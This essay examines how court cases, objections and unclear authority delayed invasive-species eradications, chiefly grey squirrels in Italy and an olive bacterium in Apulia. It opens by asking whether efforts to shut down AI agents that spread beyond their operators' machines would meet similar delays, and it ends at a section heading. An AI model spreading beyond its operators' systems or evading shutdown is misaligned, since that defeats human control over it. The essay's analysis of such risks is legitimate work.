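# Public opposition, lawsuits and slow authority as causes of failed eradications, and whether shutting down spreading AI agents would meet the same delays

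## What eradication requires and how delay can defeat it

An invasive species is a species, including a plant disease, that people have moved outside its native range, where it spreads and does harm. The most ambitious response is eradication, which means removing every individual from a defined area, with little chance of return. Eradication is easiest while the species is still rare and local. Some programmes missed that early period because opponents went to court, residents objected to poison or to the felling of trees, or no agency had both the money and the power to act. It is often hard to tell whether such delays caused the failures or only accompanied them.

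An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on computers over many steps with little human direction. If an agent spread beyond its operator's machines, lawsuits, objections or unclear authority might also slow efforts to shut it down. The biological cases are older and better documented, so they are a reasonable place to start.

### Definitions and conditions

The usual definition of eradication comes from *Eradication of Australia's vertebrate pests*, a mid-1990s feasibility study by two Australian government scientists, Bomford and O'Brien. A campaign counts as eradication only if it permanently removes every wild population from a chosen area by a fixed end date. The end date separates eradication from continuing control, in which managers kill a share of the population year after year. In containment, managers keep the species within an area without trying to remove it entirely.

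The eradication window is the period in which a population is small and confined enough to eradicate with the means available. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, warn that managers who miss it must either suppress the species for ever or do nothing. How long the window stays open depends on the organism and the budget. For established weeds it can close very early. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes of invasive plant control and native recovery* cites earlier work in national parks in which infestations larger than one hectare were unlikely to be eradicated, and suggests that the true limit may be lower. Yet between 1981 and 1989 trappers in eastern England removed 34,822 coypu, a large South American rodent, from about 19,000 square kilometres. The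 ecologist Simberloff (2008), in *We can eliminate invasions or live with them. Successful management projects*, argues against any fixed threshold beyond which nobody should try. His examples of late success, each of which cost more than $100 million, are the worldwide eradication of smallpox and the American campaign against witchweed, a parasitic plant that agencies largely removed after it had been widespread for a long time.

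Bomford and O'Brien list three conditions without which eradication cannot succeed:

1. Removal must outpace reproduction at every population density, including the very lowest.
2. Every animal able to breed must be within reach of the methods in use.
3. No animals may come in from outside, whether by migration, escape or deliberate release.

Byrom and Parkes, in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*, treat the same three as critical.

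The first condition is hardest to meet at the end of a campaign. On Raoul Island, a New Zealand territory of about 2,900 hectares, hunters needed 12 years to remove the feral goats, and the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days. The slow pace made the work harder. Survivors of each annual cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. As the vegetation recovered, the goats also had more to eat and their birth rate doubled, so hunters had to remove twice the proportion each year to keep numbers falling.

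Both pairs of authors class public and legal acceptance among the conditions that are desirable but not strictly necessary. Bomford and O'Brien add that social and political factors can still override everything else. These statements are compatible because opposition defeats a programme indirectly, by breaking one of the three essential conditions. A landowner who refuses access puts some animals out of reach, a ban on a method slows removal, and a long halt lets the population grow beyond what the assigned team can remove.

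### The arithmetic of delay

A population that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during a delay of D years. Bomford and O'Brien collected annual rates of increase for four kinds of feral animal in Australia and elsewhere, which can be converted to doubling times.

| Animal | Annual increase | Doubling time | Growth over a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feral pig | 86% | 1.1 years | 22-fold |
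| Feral goat | 75% | 1.2 years | 16-fold |
| Feral donkey | 23% | 3.3 years | 2.8-fold |
| Feral horse | 20% | 3.8 years | 2.5-fold |

These rates come from populations that culling had already thinned, leaving the survivors with plenty of food. A population near the limit its habitat can support grows more slowly, so the formula holds only for populations well below that limit.

An invented example shows how a population can outgrow a team's capacity to eradicate it during a delay. Suppose that 1,000 goats increase by 75 percent a year and that a team can shoot 2,000 goats a year. At first the herd adds only 750 goats a year, so the team can easily eradicate it. After a delay of about 21 months, the herd numbers some 2,670 and adds 2,000 a year, as many as the team can shoot. A two-year court case would therefore make eradication impossible unless someone paid for more hunters.

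Most invaders spread as well as multiply. In the simplest model, the edge of the range moves outward at a constant speed, which depends on how fast the species breeds and how far individuals move, so the occupied area grows in proportion to the square of time. The standard example is the muskrat, a North American rodent. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) recount in *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* that five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905. When the ecologist J. G. Skellam plotted the square root of the occupied area against the year, up to 1927, the points lay on a straight line, as the model predicts.

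If a species has been spreading for t years and eradication work then stops for D years, the area it occupies grows by a factor of (1 + D/t)². A halt that lasts as long as the species has already been spreading quadruples that area. The same halt multiplies the area by far more in year two of an invasion than in year thirty.

Real invasions can be worse than this because some species spread by long jumps, on the wind or in vehicles, and found distant colonies that expand and send out more migrants. *Modeling the spatial growth of cities* (2025), which borrows its mathematics from ecology, describes models of this kind in which the occupied area grows faster than the square of time. A few invasions may instead end without intervention, because animals in very small populations can fail to find mates or become inbred, a pattern that biologists call an Allee effect. Du and colleagues cite a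 worldwide data set in which 744 of 1,466 bird introductions failed to establish a population. Delay does no harm when a population dies out unaided, but nobody can count on that happening, as the five muskrats show.

Eradication also costs more over a larger area. Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues (2016), in *The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe*, compared the labour used in successful programmes and found that area predicted it well, and that adding the number of animals removed did not significantly improve the prediction. Doubling the area cut the cost per square kilometre by about a tenth, so the total cost rose by a factor of roughly 1.8. At that rate, a delay that quadruples the area multiplies the cost by a little over three. The estimate is based on eleven programmes, nearly all of which relied on checking traps daily, and it may not apply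 to insects or plant diseases.

The same finding explains why delay barely affects the feasibility of eradication when a population is closed, meaning that it cannot spread further, like rats that already fill a remote island. The area is fixed and the habitat is full, so both factors stay close to one. After ten years of argument, eradication is about as feasible as before, though the rats will have kept eating seabirds and their eggs, and a native species may have vanished.

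This holds only for a halt before the campaign starts. Once removal has begun, the survivors have room to breed again, even on an island. Genovesi's 2005 review, *Eradications of invasive alien species in Europe*, describes a rabbit eradication on a small island in the Canaries that ran out of money when it was almost complete. The suspension undid everything the first campaign had achieved.

### Where delay comes from

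**Lawsuits and prosecutions.** A court can halt eradication work with an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction applies until the court has decided the case. When the United States Navy set out to shoot feral goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The Navy then had to use only nonlethal methods, which Bomford and O'Brien report were ineffective. Prosecutors can also charge the people who carry out a removal, as in the Racconigi trial over grey squirrels in Italy.

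**Refusal of access or consent.** Simberloff writes that one mark of successful eradications is a person or agency with the authority to enforce cooperation, because a small minority who let the invader persist on their land can defeat everyone else's efforts. But refusals don't always do serious harm. Crowley, Hinchliffe and McDonald (2017), in *Conflict in invasive species management*, found that British landowners who shut out the teams removing ruddy ducks, an American species, caused only minor delays. They also describe a Canadian programme against the emerald ash borer, a wood-boring beetle, in which the food inspection agency felled ash trees across a buffer zone. The agency invited landowners to public meetings only after deciding to fell the trees, and some refused to take part in what they saw as an unfair process.

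**Disputes over method.** Objectors may accept the goal of eradication but reject the method, especially poison. Managers often have little room to compromise. Byrom and Parkes write that on large islands, even inhabited ones, only poison bait dropped from the air will meet the critical rules for eradicating rodents. This difficulty arose over rats on Lord Howe Island. Shooting provokes similar reactions. After marksmen killed more than 600 horses in an Australian national park, public criticism led to a ban on culling from the air.

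The conflict over hedgehogs on Uist, in the Scottish islands, shows how long such a dispute can last. In 2003 the state conservation agency began to trap and kill the hedgehogs because they ate the eggs of wading birds. A coalition of rescue groups wanted to move them to the mainland instead, but the agency at first refused on welfare grounds. After years of protest, and new evidence on how well relocated hedgehogs survived, the agency and the coalition began working together to move the animals. By 2010 there was still no statistically significant evidence that the birds had benefited.

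**Missing money or unclear authority** can delay an eradication even when nobody opposes it. The best-known example is *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a tropical seaweed that appeared in a small patch off Monaco in 1984. According to Simberloff, French and Monegasque agencies argued first over who was responsible, then over whether the weed would spread, and finally over what to do. By the time he wrote, it covered more than 10,000 hectares off six countries. When the same seaweed turned up in southern California, public and private bodies formed a partnership within six months. Divers covered the patches with tarpaulins and pumped in chlorine. The eradication cost about $7 million, and the state declared it a success in 2006.

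The two cases come close to an experiment on the effect of speed, since the Californian infestation was far larger at discovery than the original patch at Monaco. But they differed in more than speed. The Californians already knew from the Mediterranean what the seaweed could do, while the agencies around Monaco spent part of their delay arguing about it.

### Five questions for each case

A programme that met opposition and then failed did not necessarily fail because of the opposition. Five questions help to separate the two.

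1. Was eradication feasible at the start? If the species was already beyond the available means, no dispute could have closed the window.
2. How long did work stop? A lawsuit may last for years and halt the work for only weeks.
3. How far did the species spread meanwhile? For a closed population the answer may be "not at all".
4. Would another cause have defeated the programme anyway? Candidates include late detection, too few staff, repeated reinvasion and a method that did not work.
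5. Were the objectors right about anything? They may have exposed a real danger to health or wildlife, an unlawful procedure or a weak scientific case, and a delay that corrects such a fault has some value to set against its cost.

The first four together make up the counterfactual test of whether the eradication would have succeeded without the dispute or delay. The fourth is the easiest to neglect. Genovesi reports that Asian squirrels lived around Maratea, a small town in southern Italy, for perhaps 30 years before anyone told the national wildlife institute. By then it was probably too late to remove them. If an animal-rights group had sued the following year, people might well have blamed the lawsuit for the failure.

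### How often conflict gets in the way

No review gives a reliable rate at which opposition defeats eradications. Genovesi counted 37 successful eradications in Europe, 33 of them on islands, and attributed the small total to low public awareness, inadequate law and scarce resources. He names several projects that opposition stopped, including goat removals in Italy, and thought public resistance was probably why Europe had completed only one goat eradication. But he set out to list successes and mentions failures only as examples, so his review cannot be used to calculate the share of programmes that opponents defeated. Crowley and colleagues chose contested cases and left out the many projects that ran without conflict. Their review explains well how disputes escalate, especially where officials announce a decision and then defend it, but it cannot be used to estimate how common disputes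 are.

The nearest thing to a count comes from Robertson and colleagues, who looked for every documented attempt to clear an invasive mammal from a large area of Britain, Ireland or Belgium and found 15. Twelve succeeded, although in three of these the animals survived in neighbouring areas and could return. Robertson and colleagues do not attribute any of the three failures to opposition. A campaign against American mink in the 1960s used 77 trapper-years over an area of 184,000 square kilometres, while the successful coypu campaign used 192 on about a tenth of that area. An attempt on grey squirrels in Thetford forest used less than two trapper-years in all, and squirrel numbers in its core area kept rising. Little information survives on the third, against the edible dormouse in the early 1900s. These cases are good evidence that large eradications often fail for lack of effort, but weaker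 evidence that opposition is harmless, because the list would not include a project that objectors stopped before trapping began.

More recent surveys cover public attitudes and managers' work. *Limited global awareness of invasive alien species and little support for their management* (Novoa, Shackleton and colleagues, 2026) reports the first global survey of its kind, with 22,178 respondents in 54 countries. Fewer than half supported most of the individual control measures, and measures against vertebrates had less support than those against plants or insects. Only 41.6 percent could name an invasive species in their own country, and those who could were more willing to support control. The survey ran online, so it missed people without internet access. It also recorded opinions rather than actions, and someone who dislikes trapping may never write a letter of protest or sue. *Management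 Measures and Trends of Biological Invasions in Europe* (Garcia-Lozano, Pueyo-Ros and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,928 managers in 41 countries, who generally saw invasive species increasing in number, area and impact. The questions covered the measures managers took and the trends they saw, but not what had delayed their work.

Estimates of the cost of delay have the same gap. *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2022) puts the added cost of late management at about $1.2 trillion worldwide, whatever the reason for the delay. Haubrock and colleagues state that public intervention can delay or prevent action, but the example they develop is a crayfish in Spain whose alien status is disputed and which they do not regard as a classic case for eradication. More usefully, they point out that managers seldom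 report failures and that researchers seldom compare a programme with what would have happened without it.

Because many eradication campaigns go unreported, the known cases are not a fair sample. Simberloff observes that the Mediterranean seaweed made headlines across Europe, while the Californian success appeared on an inside page of the local press. A failed campaign against northern pike in a Californian lake reached the national newspapers and became the subject of a documentary film, but less dramatic failures often go unreported. Genovesi adds that many removals of a few newly arrived animals were probably never recorded. People are therefore more likely to remember a failure that involved lawsuits and protests than a quick success or a campaign that ran out of trappers, so anyone who works from famous cases will tend to overstate the power of opponents.

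There is also some bias in the other direction, because opposition can stop an eradication before it starts. In Sicily, the local branch of the conservation charity WWF opposed the removal of a newly introduced coypu population, and the work never began. If managers expect a fight and propose nothing, there may be no record at all. Contested cases can therefore show how a dispute delayed an eradication and whether the delay decided the outcome, but not how often this happens.

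## Grey squirrels in Italy

The eastern grey squirrel comes from North America and has replaced the native red squirrel in Britain, Ireland and northern Italy. In May 1997 Italy's National Wildlife Institute, the government agency for wildlife research, began a trial eradication of grey squirrels in a fenced park at Racconigi, south of Turin. Prosecutors halted the work the following month, and a court later convicted two of the institute's officers. An appeal court acquitted them in July 2000, but by then the squirrels had spread to the edge of the Alps, and nobody resumed the eradication.

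Both sides attribute the failure to legal delay. The biologists involved hold that the three-year halt made eradication impossible, and the advocacy group Animal Ethics agrees in *The massive killing of grey squirrels in Europe continues* (2014) that legal action delayed the plan until it was no longer feasible. The evidence indicates that the prosecution played a smaller part in the failure than either side claims.

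Most of that evidence comes from one side. Piero Genovesi, who later wrote the 2005 review of European eradications, coordinated the trial eradication and was one of the two defendants. He described the case in a conference paper, *The grey squirrel in Italy* (2000), while his appeal was pending. The fullest account is *Human dimension aspects in invasive alien species issues* (2001), which he wrote with Sandro Bertolino of the University of Turin, the institute's partner in the project. The few outside sources include a statement by Italian zoologists, a newspaper article and a philosophical paper by Perry, *Animal Rights and Environmental Wrongs* (2004), which presents the case as successful opposition by animal-rights groups to an eradication.

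### The spread before 1997

The invasion began in 1948, when an Italian diplomat brought two pairs of squirrels from Washington for the park of his villa near Turin. For about two decades their descendants stayed in the nearby woods of Stupinigi, because the surrounding farmland had few trees. They then spread along the rivers and reached hillier, more wooded country in the late 1990s. The table compares the survey figures that Genovesi and Bertolino collected for Piedmont, the region around Turin, with those in a local news report by VareseNews (2012).

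| Year | Range in km² (Genovesi and Bertolino) | Range in km² (VareseNews) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 25 | 12 |
| 1990 | 243 | over 200 |
| 1997 | 380 | – |
| 1999–2000 | 880 | 900 |
| 2012 | – | over 2,000 |

Red squirrels disappeared as the greys advanced. Reds were last seen at Stupinigi in the winter of 1979–80. Between 1970 and 1990 they lost 46 percent of their range in the area, and by 1996 they had lost 55 percent of the remainder. Bertolino (2008), in *Introduction of the American grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Europe*, attributes this to competition for food and reports no evidence of open aggression. Grey squirrels digest acorns more efficiently than reds and steal many of the seeds that reds store for the winter. The reds then grow less and raise fewer young, until the local population dies out. In Britain grey squirrels also carry a virus that kills reds and can make greys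 replace them 17 to 25 times faster, but nobody had recorded it in Italy by 2008.

Scientists reported the squirrels in a regional publication in 1980 and first proposed eradication in 1987. In 1995 the University of Turin gave the local administration an eradication plan, and the institute wrote to two ministries and to the regional and provincial governments to urge action. None of them began a campaign. Under Italian law the regions and provinces were responsible for controlling pests, and the institute could advise them but not run a control programme itself.

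### Consultation and trapping

The institute and the university decided to start with a small trial to test the method and see how much work a full eradication would need. They took the idea from the British coypu campaign, which had begun the same way. They chose a method that would cause less suffering than the usual British ones, anticoagulant poison and shooting into nests, as Genovesi and Bertolino describe in *Linee guida per il controllo dello Scoiattolo grigio* (2001), their guidelines for the environment ministry. The team would catch the squirrels alive, anaesthetise them with halothane gas and then kill them with an overdose.

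The institute sent the project to the main environmental associations and changed it in response to their comments, which included one association's request for the anaesthetic. Most of the associations, including WWF, then approved the plan, but the League Against Vivisection (LAV) and the League Against Hunting (LAC) did not. At a meeting in Turin in early April 1997, animal-rights groups proposed sending the squirrels back to North America, or neutering and releasing them. The scientists rejected both ideas as unfeasible. Later that month, they presented the trial to the regional council's environment commission and obtained a commitment from the local authorities to carry out the full eradication afterwards.

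The meeting with the animal-rights groups took place only about a month before trapping began. Genovesi and Bertolino concede that, in their haste, they did not leave enough time to inform the public. They hurried because they expected the squirrels to reach the Alps in 1999 and wanted the full eradication to begin by 1998.

Descriptions of the park's size vary between 150 and 170 hectares. The squirrels lived in its 70 hectares of old woodland, at a density of about five per hectare, or some 350 animals. The team spread 162 wire cage traps through the woodland and checked them at least once a day. In eight days they caught and killed 188 squirrels, more than half the estimated population. Genovesi's earlier paper gives about ten days and the zoologists' statement gives two weeks, but the catch rate supports eight days. At 0.15 squirrels per trap per night, 162 traps would take just under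 eight nights to catch 188. The squirrels lost consciousness in less than a minute, and the traps caught no other species.

Genovesi acknowledges that the trial at Racconigi stopped too early to show what full removal would have required. Bertolino and Genovesi (2003), in *Spread and attempted eradication of the grey squirrel*, state that preliminary results showed eradication to be feasible. But the first half of a population is easier to catch than the rest, as hunters found with the goats on Raoul Island. In a removal trial, the catch should fall as the animals become scarce, and the rate of decline indicates how much work it will take to catch the last of them. When Genovesi plotted the Racconigi catches against the running total, the trend explained only 16 percent of the variation.

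### The charges and the verdicts

The trial stopped in June 1997. Accounts disagree about who was behind the case. Genovesi blames three radical animal-rights groups without naming them. Gallavotti and Alleva (2000) name LAV and LAC in *Scoiattoli americani, un'invasione*, a report in the newspaper *L'Unità*. Italy's national society of zoologists, the Unione Zoologica Italiana (2000), reports that prosecutors in Saluzzo, a town near Racconigi, halted the trial after a complaint from the Piedmont branch of Legambiente, an environmental association. Petrachi also names Legambiente in *Sciurus Carolinensis goes to Europe* (2021), a student law review article that draws on Perry.

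The zoologists' version is the most credible because they wrote within weeks of the conviction and had no reason to invent a complaint from Legambiente, whose national office supported the project. LAV and LAC led the public opposition and may also have complained to the prosecutors.

The prosecutors charged Genovesi and the institute's director with three kinds of offence.

1. **Illegal hunting.** This covered hunting in a park and hunting by prohibited means.
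2. **Cruelty to animals.** The charge concerned two females that the team had killed while they were still nursing young.
3. **Damage to state property.** In Italian law wild animals belong to the state.

Petrachi writes that a nursing female died in a poisoned trap, and that Legambiente saw this as a breach of its agreement with the institute. Petrachi is wrong about the poison, since every account from the time describes live capture followed by an overdose of anaesthetic. The zoologists say the young of the nursing females were already partly weaned.

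The hunting charge depended on whether the eradication trial was research or pest control. The institute authorised all wildlife research in Italy and needed nobody's permission for its own. But if killing about 200 squirrels was pest control, only the region or the provinces could order it, and the institute's officers had hunted illegally. The institute relied on an article of the 1992 hunting law that covered the temporary capture and ringing of animals, which was a weak basis for a project in which the team killed every animal it caught. The zoologists, who supported the defendants, listed this reading of the law among the reasons for the conviction. They also conceded that the 1992 law had no provision for removing alien species that harm native wildlife.

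The court in Saluzzo convicted both men of illegal hunting and cruelty. *L'Unità* places the court case in Turin, probably confusing the court with the appeal court there. Genovesi dates the verdict to December 1999, while the zoologists date it to November. His date is probably more reliable, since he was a defendant and gave it in two separate accounts. The court imposed a fine of about $1,500 and 20 days in jail, which it commuted to a further $750. It acquitted the men of damaging state property after an environment ministry official testified that the trial eradication had served to protect another piece of state property, the red squirrel.

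The appeal court in Turin acquitted the defendants of all charges in July 2000. Petrachi gives June, but the defendants' own accounts agree on July. According to Genovesi and Bertolino, however, the judges also wrote that eradication contradicts the principle of conservation in the 1992 law, because conservation requires the protection of all species. An official who ordered the removal of the remaining squirrels would therefore still have risked prosecution. Scientists working on an olive disease in Apulia later faced the same risk.

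### The objectors' case

The opponents' arguments from 1997 survive mainly in the accounts of the people they opposed. Some of their campaign was crude. They named the squirrels Cip and Ciop, after the Italian versions of Disney's Chip and Dale, and the press compared the anaesthetic box to a Nazi gas chamber. They also had a serious moral position. *Environmental wrongs and animal rights* (2015), a paper on how animal-rights groups and conservation biologists deal with each other, explains that nearly all such groups believe an animal has a right to live out its natural life, so killing it is wrong except in extreme cases such as self-defence. On that view, the benefit to another species does not justify killing a squirrel. Gallavotti and Alleva accepted the need to act against the grey squirrels but still called the animal an innocent victim of human carelessness.

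The objectors also claimed that eradication is always impossible, that grey squirrels do not replace reds, and that neutering would have worked. Giorgio Celli, an entomologist who presented a popular television programme, supported these claims. The coypu campaign disproves the first. The second conflicts with more than a century of experience in Britain, where red squirrels fell from several million to about 160,000. By 2010, red squirrels had also disappeared from about 1,689 square kilometres in Italy, according to a presentation by the national environmental institute, ISPRA.

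Neutering was harder to argue against, and Genovesi and Bertolino admit that they struggled to do so in public. Their opponents promised a plan based on neutering but never produced one. *Environmental wrongs and animal rights* sides with the objectors on this point, arguing that neutering or relocation would have satisfied both camps. Citing Perry, it adds that the institute had rejected the alternatives largely because of their cost. But the paper doesn't estimate how long it would take to operate on thousands of squirrels. According to the ministry guidelines, surgical sterilisation is unworkable at that scale and worth considering only for small, local groups.

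Relocating the squirrels to North America might have saved no lives. Genovesi and Bertolino point out that food and space limit how many squirrels a wood there can hold. Released animals would push the population above that limit, and roughly as many squirrels would then die as people had released. Relocation could also have carried disease into the native population. Americans also hunt grey squirrels for meat.

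The scientists argued that killing a few thousand squirrels at once would avoid killing many more later. British experience supports them. In Britain's state forests alone, workers killed 174,000 grey squirrels between 1965 and 1972 without eliminating the species. This argument is an answer to anyone concerned mainly with total suffering, but not to someone who thinks each killing is wrong in itself.

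The objectors' strongest argument was that the institute was carrying out the first stage of a pest control plan without clear power to do so under the 1992 law. The judges at the first trial agreed. The institute might have avoided the hunting charge if the region had ordered the trial eradication and provincial wardens had set the traps, but that would have depended on authorities that had so far done nothing.

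### Whether the prosecution closed the window

Genovesi and Bertolino maintain in the ministry guidelines that eradication was feasible in 1997. The squirrels lived in scattered woods on farmland, at least seven kilometres from the continuous forests of the Alps. Two British specialists, Gurnell and Lurz, wrote that year that eradication would very probably succeed, but that further delay would make it much harder.

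A rough calculation supports them. Genovesi and Bertolino put the 1997 population at between 2,500 and 6,400. The lower figure is based on an average density of 1.27 squirrels per hectare of woodland, which implies about 2,000 hectares of occupied woods. The guidelines recommend one trap for every half hectare, one worker for every 20 to 50 traps, and three to six months of continuous trapping. At those rates, trapping the whole population would have taken between 20 and 100 person-years, compared with 192 trapper-years for the coypu campaign. The estimate leaves out the search for the last few squirrels, which could have added a great deal of work.

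The prosecution held up work for three years. According to VareseNews, the range doubled about every 4.6 years during the 1990s, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in three years. The surveys show a larger increase, from 380 to 880 square kilometres between 1997 and 1999, a factor of 2.3. Better searching may explain part of this increase, because the edge of the range was poorly known. As late as January 2000, the zoologists put the area at "at least" 270 square kilometres. But a computer model of the invasion also produced faster spread from 1997 onwards, so much of the increase was probably real.

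By either figure, the larger area alone would not have made eradication infeasible. If costs rise with area as Robertson and colleagues found for other mammals, the halt made the eradication 1.5 to 2 times as expensive. The enlarged range was still less than a twentieth of the area from which British trappers had removed the coypu.

The kind of land mattered more, because by the winter of 1999–2000 the squirrels had reached the hills around Turin and probably the foothills of the Alps. In continuous forest a few animals can easily escape the traps, and judging by the Italian populations, four to six are enough to start again. The Turin hills are also full of fenced private gardens, which trappers could not enter without permission. The guidelines still describe no insurmountable biological obstacle. They conclude that eradication remained possible in theory but would now need very large funds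 and a single body with exceptional powers to trap on all public and private land. Bertolino later wrote that the obstacles were "logistical, political and social".

The campaign would probably have failed even without the prosecution. Racconigi held about 350 squirrels, at most a seventh of the Piedmont population. After the trial eradication there, the region or the provinces would still have had to authorise a full eradication, pay for it and train the trappers. The institute thought the full eradication had to begin by 1998 and expected the squirrels to reach the Alps in 1999. The region and provinces had taken no action since the first warnings, and the coypu campaign had lasted eight years. Even if they had started promptly, the squirrels would probably have spread into the hills before trappers could remove them all.

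Genovesi and Bertolino give incompatible accounts in one paper of when it became too late to eradicate the squirrels. They write that the three-year suspension let the squirrels spread until eradication became unfeasible. A few paragraphs later, after criticising the local authorities for ignoring repeated appeals, they write that "time had already expired" when the institute decided to begin the trial. The second statement deserves more weight because it weakens their own case against the people who had prosecuted Genovesi.

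In a smaller case in the same region, the local health authority removed a colony within two years of its release, under the same hunting law that caused so much trouble at Racconigi. The town council of Trecate, in eastern Piedmont, released six grey squirrels in a park for decoration in 1994. After repeated requests, the authority removed the colony in 1996, and nobody saw a squirrel in the park from 1997 onwards. The removal may have been incomplete, because in 1999 a car killed a grey squirrel about 29 kilometres away, in the Ticino valley, and monitoring then found the species was widespread there.

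The prosecution ended a late attempt that already had only a modest chance of success, and it probably discouraged the region and the provinces from trying again. Years of inaction had done more than the prosecution to end the chance of eradication. If the authorities had begun in 1990, when the squirrels' range was about 240 square kilometres, a three-year lawsuit might have left them with roughly the 1997 range, which most experts still considered manageable.

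### The second round

After 1997 the pressure to act came mostly from abroad. France and Switzerland feared that the squirrels would cross their borders. In December 1999 the standing committee of the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty to which Italy belongs, urged the country to remove the legal and administrative obstacles to eradication. The committee issued two more recommendations, in 2005 and 2007, and in 2008 it opened a case file on Italy's failure to comply, which remained open until 2016. A case file subjects a government to regular public scrutiny but cannot force it to act. In 2006 Italian scientists proposed removing the Ticino population before it could reach Switzerland. Two years later the authorities were still considering the plan, although no lawsuit was blocking it.

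A larger programme began only with EC-SQUARE, a project in Piedmont, Lombardy and Liguria under LIFE, the European Union's environmental fund. The project's own summary, EC-SQUARE (2019), lists its aims as conserving red squirrels, limiting the presence of greys, improving habitat and informing the public. Although the project's title included the word "eradication", it no longer aimed to clear greys from the whole of northern Italy.

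This time the regional government took charge of the legal side, which met the main objection of 1997. In a December 2011 resolution, the Regione Piemonte (2012) made an economic case as well as an ecological one, warning that squirrels could take 10 to 15 percent of the hazelnut crop in the Langhe hills, a loss of €2 million to €3 million a year. In a second resolution, in September 2012, it stated that the regional executive had the power to order control and that provincial wardens must carry it out.

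Opponents still went to court again, and in 2012 an appeal suspended trapping in Piedmont. By then grey squirrels occupied about 2,000 square kilometres, and the authorities had given up on eradicating them from the region more than a decade earlier, so the suspension cannot have been what prevented eradication. It could still have harmed red squirrels locally, since the trapping was meant to protect the woods where they survived.

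In May 2013 nine groups, including LAV and LAC, also called a demonstration in Lombardy, at the entrance to a park in Legnano, near Milan, after failing to persuade the town council to use other methods. They demanded that the authorities sterilise the squirrels instead of killing them (VareseNews 2013). Another group denied that the animals in the park threatened any other species, in a press note that Somazzi (2013) published on a local news site under the headline *GIU' LE MANI DAGLI SCOIATTOLI GRIGI!* ("hands off the grey squirrels"). LAV made a similar complaint that September, in a statement in VareseNews' *Gli animalisti* (2013), but acknowledged that in Liguria the authorities were only sterilising the squirrels.

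Liguria thus became a test of surgical sterilisation, the method the objectors had wanted since 1997. The squirrels there lived mainly in and around a park at Nervi, on the edge of Genoa, where the city council had released five of them in 1966. They were tame and easy to catch because visitors fed them, and the sea, busy roads and houses hindered their spread. These conditions made surgery practicable, but it was slow. Sterilising the squirrels reportedly took 60 days, while a team could have trapped and killed the same number in eight. If the same ratio held for the Piedmont population of 1997, the 20 to 100 person-years estimated above would become 150 to 750. Sterilised animals also go on eating the red squirrels' food until they die. Sterilisation is therefore a reasonable compromise for a small, enclosed colony in a city park, where residents would otherwise block any action, but it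 could not have replaced trapping across Piedmont.

### Landowners who refused access

Landowners, as well as lawsuits, hindered eradication by keeping trappers out. A single closed garden can shelter enough squirrels to restart a population. In *Restricted access to private properties limits management of invasive alien species*, Bertolino, Vimercati and colleagues (2021) describe three Italian grey squirrel populations that were harder to eradicate locally because owners would not let trappers in. They also reviewed 29 papers on why owners refuse and what managers can do about it. According to Stellenbosch University's summary of the study (2021), access should be forced by law only as a last resort.

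Owners refused in Umbria, in central Italy, where a separate population had established itself far from Piedmont. Another LIFE project, U-SAVEREDS, set out to eradicate it, and the planners took residents' opinions into account from the start. La Morgia (2016) built a Bayesian decision network, a model that estimates the likely results of each possible action and compares their value. On ecological grounds alone, the model gave priority to the core of the squirrels' range and to outlying areas from which they might spread. Adding residents' attitudes changed the plan only slightly but lowered the expected benefit of trapping in districts where support was weak.

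Owners' refusals reportedly delayed the work in Umbria by 15 months, but the project later succeeded. The size of the population helps to explain why. Even if the squirrels had spread as fast as they did in Piedmont in the 1990s, the area they occupied would have grown by only about a fifth during the delay. The project also had money and a legal mandate, so it could resume as soon as the owners relented. At Racconigi, the institute had neither the authority to continue nor a partner ready to take over.

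### Changes in the law

European Union law now clearly answers the legal question of 1997. The Invasive Alien Species Regulation, adopted in 2014, applies directly in every member state, and the grey squirrel has been on its list of species of Union-wide concern since 2016. When a listed species turns up in a new area, the government must eradicate it promptly. A government can obtain an exemption if eradication is technically impossible, if the cost is disproportionate or if the available methods would seriously harm people or other species. It must then keep the population from spreading to other member states, a duty that ISPRA emphasises in its action plan for Italy. The methods must also spare the animals avoidable pain, so objectors can still go to court over how trappers kill them.

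Italy also amended its hunting law in 2015 to provide for the control and eradication of alien species. In a March 2016 resolution, the Regione Piemonte treated the grey squirrel as one of the alien species covered by the amended law. A 2017 decree put the European rules into effect and assigned part of the money from fines to eradication. If these rules had existed in 1997, prosecutors would have found it much harder to describe removing an invasive species as illegal hunting, although the institute might still have needed an order from the region.

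The authorities have been slow to act despite a clear legal duty. Bertolino, La Morgia and Genovesi completed a national management plan in May 2020, but Petrachi reports that the authorities had not put it into effect by early 2021. The three scientists produced a new version in February 2023. In an undated VareseNews interview, *This is why we need to get rid of grey squirrels*, the zoologist Adriano Martinoli argues for removing the species from Emilia-Romagna, which neither LIFE project covered, and from other regions.

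## The olive tree disease in Apulia

*Xylella fastidiosa* is a bacterium from the Americas that lives in the xylem, the vessels that carry water up from a plant's roots. As it multiplies, it blocks the vessels and the plant dries out. In October 2013 scientists in Bari identified it in dying olive trees near Gallipoli, in Apulia, southern Italy. Nobody had found it in Europe before. EU rules obliged Italy to fell infected trees and, in some areas, the healthy trees around them. Growers and environmentalists resisted, and in December 2015 prosecutors in the city of Lecce halted the felling and placed ten people under investigation, including scientists who had discovered the outbreak.

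The halt lasted seven months, and the disease kept moving north. As with the squirrels at Racconigi, it is easy to overstate the effect of the legal action. The EU had stopped insisting on eradication in the province of Lecce seven months before the prosecutors acted, because the bacterium was already too widespread there. The halt could have made a difference only at the northern edge of the outbreak, and published models suggest that even there the difference was small.

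### Why the rules covered healthy trees

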